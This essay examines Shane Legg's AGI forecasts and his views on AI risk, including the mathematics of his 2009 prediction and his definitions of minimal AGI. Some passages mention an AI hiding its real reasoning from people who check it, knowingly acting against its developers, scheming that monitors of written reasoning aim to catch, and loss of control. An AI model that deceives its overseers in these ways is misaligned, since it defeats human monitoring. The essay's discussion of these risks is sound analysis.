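He had also become less certain about Good's intelligence explosion, and no longer presented it as the automatic result of building a larger machine. He still expected people to scale up the first human-level AI, and thought the machine would probably begin to improve itself only after that. He said self-improvement "could be very fast, could be impossible", because extra computing power might bring sharply diminishing returns.

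Legg wanted much more money for work on AI risk, but warned that money alone would not help much and might make things worse. He thought the bigger problem was cultural. The subject would stay on the fringe until people took seriously the idea of human-level AI in their lifetimes. By then, he feared, large companies or governments might "secretly panic" and start an arms race.

### Legg's statements from DeepMind

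By 2023 Legg was chief AGI scientist at Google DeepMind, and AI risk was a mainstream subject. In May he signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, which called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Legg and Anderson (2023) discussed how to build AGI safely and ethically in *The transformative potential of AGI*, a TED conversation with nearly 785,000 views.

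Legg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in an October 2023 interview that he doubted anyone could contain a very capable system, so developers would have to give it good values from the start. The system would need a good model of the world, a deep understanding of ethics and reliable reasoning. Before acting, it would work out the likely consequences of its options and judge them by the ethical principles that people had given it. People would check that it reasoned this way.

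This proposal deals with the machine's own goals, which Legg left out of the thesis. But a system can understand ethics without caring about it. If it hides its real reasoning, people checking the reasoning it displays may not notice.

DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, from April 2025, is far more detailed. Legg is one of about thirty authors, so the paper is better evidence of what he was willing to endorse than of his personal views. It concentrates on misuse, where a person uses AI to do harm, and misalignment, where an AI knowingly acts against its developers' intentions. Misalignment can arise when developers reward the wrong behaviour, or when they reward the right behaviour but the AI learns a different goal that happened to produce the same behaviour in training. The paper recommends training methods to prevent misalignment, and monitoring and restrictions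 in case the training fails.

The paper allows that AI could speed up its own development, but assumes that abilities will not jump suddenly without a similar jump in computing power or other inputs. If so, developers can test their safety methods on weaker systems first. This is more hopeful than the Halloween scenario, and it offers a way out of the chicken-and-egg problem, because researchers can now study systems that are less capable than AGI but work in a similar way.

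On 16 September 2026 Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays about AGI. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, reports that Legg is its managing editor and one of its three directors, with Demis Hassabis and James Manyika. Their launch essay lists cybersecurity and biological risks as current concerns, along with "the potential for loss of control in future self-improving systems". Good had also raised the concern about loss of control, in words that Legg cut when he quoted him.

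According to a disclaimer on the DeepMind Institute website, the essays reflect their authors' ideas, not Google's official view, so Legg may not agree with all of them. In one, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan argue that AI systems' written reasoning must stay readable so that people can monitor it for scheming and deception. The approach Legg described to Patel also depends on readable reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), Shah and Dragan see a worrying decline in transparency in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

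In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) revise Good's picture of a single machine that leaves everyone behind. They argue that the next intelligence explosion will be social, with groups of AI agents achieving more than any one model can. Hutter was less sure in 2012. He wrote that ant colonies seem more intelligent than single ants, but that adding individuals to a decision does not clearly improve it. If the 2026 essay is right, making each agent safe may not be enough, because harm could also come from how agents interact.

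When the institute launched, Legg told the Financial Times that AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls. This is close to his position in 2008, when he wanted people to prepare before the machines arrived. But he was then a doctoral student asking researchers to take a small probability seriously. Now he helps lead a company that is trying to build AGI. He thinks nobody has achieved it yet, but he describes progress as "very, very fast". His warning is better informed now, but he also has a commercial interest in how companies respond to it.

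Four days earlier Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had said that the industry must slow down. He wanted companies to release their most advanced models more slowly, without pausing development altogether. Constantin reports that Legg called this "interesting directionally" and "worth considering", and 凤凰网 adds that Legg wanted serious discussion of how it would work. Slower releases would give outsiders more time to prepare, but they would not necessarily stop a company from building a much larger machine and keeping it for internal use, the step that Legg had said would follow "for sure".

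## Legg's dates for human-level AI, 2009 to 2026

The thesis gives no date for human-level AI, but in a December 2009 blog post Legg wrote that he had been predicting it for 2025 for the past ten years, and he now tried to quantify how sure he was. He has discussed the forecast many times since, including with Patel in October 2023, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, and with the mathematician Hannah Fry in December 2025, in *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*, an episode of Google DeepMind's podcast.

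| Date | Forecast | Target |
|---|---|---|
| From 1999, by Legg's account | "in the year 2025" | "roughly human level AGI" |
| December 2009 | Mode "about 2025", expected value "a bit higher at 2028", 90% credibility region 2018 to 2036 | The same |
| 2011 interview on the forum LessWrong | 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028, 90% by 2050 | "human-level machine intelligence", if no catastrophe halts progress |
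| December 2011 | "unchanged": a log-normal distribution with mean 2028 and mode 2025 | "human level AGI", if "nothing crazy happens" |
| December 2011 | "within the next 8 years" | "an impressive proto-AGI" |
| October 2023 | "a 50% chance that we have AGI by 2028" | A machine that can do the cognitive things "people can typically do" |
| December 2025 | Still 50-50 by 2028 | "minimal AGI" |
| December 2025 | "three, four, five, six years later" | "full AGI" |
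| 25 November 2026 | 65% before 2028 | Minimal AGI |

The two years in Legg's 2009 forecast come from the same probability distribution. The mode, 2025, was the year he thought most likely. The mean, 2028, was the average of all the years he thought possible, weighted by probability, and it was later than the mode because he gave some probability to the 2030s. He wrote that he had become more systematic, not more pessimistic.

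Legg has given slightly different dates for the origin of his forecast. A year after the 2009 post, he dated it to 1999, but he told Patel that he formed his view around 2001, after reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

### Two sets of reasons

By 2009 Legg no longer saw computing power as the main obstacle, so his forecast depended on how soon someone would find the right algorithms. He was then working among neuroscientists, and the brain looked to him like "a fairly sensible looking AGI design". It learned from reward by correcting its own predictions, which matched temporal difference learning, a method machine-learning researchers already used. It also seemed to switch between acting from habit and planning with an internal model of the world.

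When Legg asked leading experts whether they would understand this system within ten years, they told him they already had a pretty good idea of how it worked. He thought the range of designs worth trying shrank exponentially with the number of such hints. For example, if ten independent hints each ruled out half of the remaining designs, only about one in a thousand would be left. The cortex was the hard part, but he expected machine learning to supply a substitute for it within ten years.

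In 2023 he gave Patel a different explanation. Kurzweil had convinced him that computing power and the amount of data in the world would grow exponentially for decades. Algorithms that could use huge amounts of both would become increasingly valuable, so people would look for them. Better algorithms would make computers and data more valuable and attract more investment. Legg also worked out that in the 2020s it should become possible to train a model on much more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and he expected major developments to follow.

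This second explanation fits what happened very well. Somebody who hears or reads 30,000 words a day for 80 years takes in just under 900 million words. In 2020 OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion word fragments, hundreds of times as much. (People also take in sights and sounds, so the comparison depends on what counts as data.)

But the 2009 post doesn't mention the growth of data. Legg may have left out an old reason because the post was a review of what he had learned that year, or hindsight may have led him to remember the argument as better than it was. The large language models that make 2028 look plausible today owe much more to scale than to discoveries about the brain's reward system, so if the date turns out to be right, the reasons he published at the time will only partly explain why.

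### The curve behind the dates

The mode and the mean are enough to reconstruct Legg's whole forecast, because he said that it was log-normal. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the waiting time follows an ordinary bell curve. The waiting time itself can't be negative, and it has a long tail to allow for severe delays. Counting from the start of 2010, the mode is 15 years away and the mean is 18:

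mode = e^(μ − σ²) = 15

mean = e^(μ + σ²/2) = 18

median = e^μ

Here μ sets the curve's centre and σ its spread. Dividing the mean by the mode gives e^(1.5σ²) = 1.2, so σ is about 0.35. The median is then 16.9 years, which is near the end of 2026, so under this curve AGI had about an even chance of arriving by now.

The usual 90% interval leaves out 5% at each end. For this curve it runs from about 2019 to 2040, which is wider than Legg's stated 2018 to 2036. The shortest span that contains 90% of the probability runs from early 2018 to mid-2037. That is very close to his figures, and "credibility region" is a natural name for it, so he probably made no serious mistake. But a reader who assumed equal tails would think Legg saw a 5% chance of AGI arriving after 2036, when his curve puts it at about 9%.

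Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-term consequences of AI, thought the range was too narrow for another reason. In a comment on the 2009 post, he doubted that most people with similar ability and knowledge to Legg's would make similar predictions. If they wouldn't, he argued, Legg would need a good explanation of why they disagreed to be 90% sure of such a short period.

Legg replied that he knew very few people who followed theoretical neuroscience, cared about its use for AGI and thought about the growth of computing power. Those he had asked gave roughly similar estimates, though he admitted that this was "quite likely a selection bias". Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum of MIT as a well-qualified person who disagreed very strongly. "Let's hope that he's right," Legg answered. He added that Tenenbaum came from cognitive science, a field Legg thought unlikely to help much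 with AGI. Shulman asked how much cognitive science Legg had read, and Legg said not a lot.

Shulman had the stronger argument. People who study the brain in order to build AGI, and who also expect computing power to keep growing exponentially, are likely to expect AGI soon, so their agreement adds little evidence. By contrast, in a survey of 26 contributors to a volume on emerging technologies, backed by the US National Science Foundation, the median date for AI equivalent to the human brain was 2085. Legg's central date now looks far better than that. But Shulman was objecting to Legg's confidence, and one event cannot show whether 90% was the right level. If AGI arrives in 2030, that will fit both Legg's range and one twice as wide.

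In the 2011 interview, Legg gave a 90% chance of human-level AI by 2050. His curve reaches 90% much earlier, in 2036, and is at about 99% by 2050, although the two forecasts nearly agree about the middle of the range. Yet that December he called his prediction unchanged and repeated the curve's mode and mean.

### Repeating "50% by 2028"

Fry told Legg that he had been "incredibly consistent" in giving AGI a 50-50 chance by 2028, and Legg pointed to his blog from 2009. The wording of his forecast has barely changed since 2011, but the forecast itself has, because the same 50% chance now covers fewer years.

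Suppose someone thinks a parcel has a 50% chance of arriving this week, 10% for each day from Monday to Friday. If it has not come by Thursday night, the chance that it will come on Friday is 10% out of the remaining 60%, or about 17%. Someone who still says 50% must have learned something encouraging, perhaps that the delivery van is nearby.

The same calculation works for Legg's curve. The table has two columns for the curve because "by 2028" could mean by the start or the end of that year.

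| If AGI has not arrived by | Curve: arrival by end of 2027 | Curve: arrival by end of 2028 | Legg's figure at about that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2011 | 57% | 63% | 50% by 2028 |
| October 2023 | 40% | 49% | 50% by 2028 |
| End of 2025 | 24% | 34% | 50% by 2028 |
| End of 2026 | 13% | 25% | 65% before 2028 |

In 2023 Legg was still close to his old curve. By December 2025 he was clearly more optimistic than it, and his latest figure is five times what the curve would give for 2027. (Starting the curve in 2012, after his December 2011 post, changes the 13% only to 14%.)

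Moving from 13% to 65% takes strong evidence. The odds rise from about 0.15:1 to 1.9:1, so what Legg has seen since 2009 would have to be about 12 times as likely if AGI arrives in 2027 as if it arrives later. That isn't absurd, because the curve dates from a time when no program could hold a sensible conversation, and it takes no account of large language models. But the 65% then rests almost entirely on a judgement of recent systems, and Legg's long record of naming 2028 adds little support.

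The other possibility is that the target has become easier.

### What counts as minimal AGI

It's hard to say exactly what Legg was predicting in 2009, because "roughly human level AGI" had no agreed meaning. He told Fry in the Google DeepMind episode that he had suggested the term AGI to the researcher Ben Goertzel as a name for a field of study. People online then began to use it for a kind of machine and ask when it would arrive, though nobody had settled on a definition. In 2011 Legg called "human level" a "rather vague term", since a machine would be better than people at some things and worse at others.

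Legg's later definition has three levels. Minimal AGI can do at least the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. Full AGI can do everything human minds have been capable of, including inventing a new theory of physics or composing a great symphony. Artificial superintelligence goes far beyond full AGI, though Legg said every definition of superintelligence he had tried had significant problems.

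Legg's forecast first used the label "minimal" in 2025, but he had already defined AGI for Patel by what people can typically do, so he did not lower the bar between those two interviews. It is less clear whether he lowered it between 2009 and 2023. "Roughly human level" could easily mean the level of an ordinary person, but it could also suggest a machine able to do the work of a good scientist. Such a machine would be closer to full AGI under the newer scheme, and Legg's December 2025 dates for full AGI point to the early 2030s.

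Minimal AGI is in any case a demanding standard, because Legg's test for it has two stages:

1. The AI takes a very large set of tasks, perhaps thousands, on which the testers know how people typically perform. If it falls short on any of them, it fails.
2. If it passes, a team spends a month or more looking for some other cognitive task that people can typically do and the AI can't. The team may examine the inside of the system. If it finds such a task, the AI fails.

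The second stage guards against a system that has been trained to do well on the known tests, but it leaves a good deal to judgement. Legg doesn't say what share of people must be able to do something before it counts as typical. A more patient team might also find a failure that the first one missed, but Legg accepts this, reasoning that if a determined team can't find a gap, then for practical purposes there isn't one.

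In 2025 Legg said that AI systems were still poor at learning new skills over a long period, as a person does in a new job, and shaky at reasoning about what they saw. For example, they might not allow for a car looking smaller because it was further away, and they had trouble counting the lines that met at a point in a diagram. He thought some of these problems needed a particular kind of training data and others needed new designs, such as a memory for recent events that the system gradually absorbs into its main model. He saw no fundamental obstacle and guessed that minimal AGI would take about two years, but said that it could be one or five.

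Legg believes that much of the disagreement about dates is about definitions. When people tell him that AGI is 15 or 20 years away, he often finds that they mean something else by the word, and in some cases he agrees with them about what will happen. Definitions also matter when comparing Legg's forecast with that of his co-founder Demis Hassabis. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* reports that in August 2026 Hassabis said he expected AGI within two to three years. Hassabis wants to assess AGI with an "Einstein Test", which suggests he means something more like full AGI. His date for that is earlier than Legg's, although it sounds later than Legg's 65% before 2028.

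### Forecasts that have come due

Nobody can check Legg's main forecast yet, but he also made a smaller one, for a "proto-AGI" by the end of 2019. In a December 2011 post, he described it as a system that would have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learnt rather than programmed, and would solve a range of simple problems, including new ones.

The prediction missed its deadline. Separate programs had learned each of the abilities by then, at least in a rudimentary form, but nobody had combined them. The usual candidate for such a system is DeepMind's Gato, released in May 2022, about two and a half years late. Gato was a single neural network that could play Atari games, describe pictures, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm. It met most of the description, but it did not process sound and usually needed extra training before it could handle an unfamiliar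 task. One reader of the old forecast guessed that a determined team could have built something like Gato in 2019. That may be true, but Legg had predicted that he would see such a system, not just that one would be possible.

In 2011, the interviewer also asked Legg for a milestone after which he would expect human-level AI within five years. Legg suggested a machine that learns to play a really wide range of games from what it sees, and carries its understanding from one game to another. DeepMind's first well-known Atari player, in 2013, did not qualify, because it learned each game from scratch. SIMA 2, which the company presented in November 2025, comes much closer. It plays many three-dimensional games by watching the screen and working the controls, and it can apply what it has learned to games it has never played. If SIMA 2 meets the milestone, Legg's five-year estimate implies human-level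 AI by late 2030.

Proto-AGI and the supercomputer speed Legg had predicted for 2020 both came slightly late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found a similar pattern when he compared recent forecasts with 18 months of progress. The public, AI experts and "superforecasters" with strong records in geopolitics had all expected AI to advance more slowly than it did. Leaders of AI companies were the main group to expect faster progress than occurred, but they were only slightly off. What they expected in six months tended to take six to 18. This is some reason to take Legg's 65% seriously and also to suspect that it is a little high, but not a very strong one, because 18 months is a short test and none of these forecasters' predictions of AGI itself has been confirmed yet.

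### Has it already arrived?

When Legg gave 2025 as his date, he added that when AGI arrived, sceptics would deny it. That date has passed, and some people now say that AGI is here, but Legg is among those who disagree. According to Constantin, he told the Financial Times in September 2026 that it was premature to declare AGI achieved.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig claimed as early as October 2023, the month of Patel's interview, that AGI had arrived. They argued in the magazine *Noema* that the leading language models qualified because they could discuss almost any topic, in many languages, and perform tasks for which nobody had specifically trained them. They thought the models had serious flaws but were still general, much as the first general-purpose computers were general despite being slow and unreliable. Legg also hears a simpler version of the argument from people outside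 the industry, who tell him that AI speaks more languages than they do and is better at mathematics, and ask in what way it isn't intelligent.

These people disagree mostly about what counts as AGI, not about what the machines can do. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig ask whether a system has broad abilities, while Legg asks whether it still has gaps that would be surprising in a person. He has not shifted his standard to keep AGI out of reach, because he described it to Patel three years ago. The disagreement also makes the joke about sceptics hard to score. Anyone who thinks AGI has arrived can count the joke as correct, with Legg as one of the sceptics, but everyone else can't judge it yet.

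The DeepMind Institute's launch essay, which Legg co-wrote, refers to a time "as we near AGI". Its standard is stricter than minimal AGI, requiring all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. It acknowledges, according to Constantin, that current systems still fail at some basic tasks, and says that the directors expect those gaps to close soon.

Two months later, AI systems helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, and a computer checked the proof. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists the proof among several mathematical and scientific results from a span of ten days. People still chose the problems and supplied the initial strategies. Legg reserves extraordinary achievements of this kind for full AGI, yet he does not yet count the systems involved as minimal AGI.

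That isn't a contradiction, because a machine stays below the minimum if there is a single ordinary task it can't do. But a system evidently doesn't have to pass through the levels in order, and the arrival of minimal AGI may be a poor signal of when AI becomes powerful enough to matter. Legg told Fry that people need to track a system's strengths and weaknesses separately, since it can be superhuman in one area and fragile in another. A machine that can't reliably count the lines in a diagram may still be able to overturn a field of mathematics or break into a computer network.
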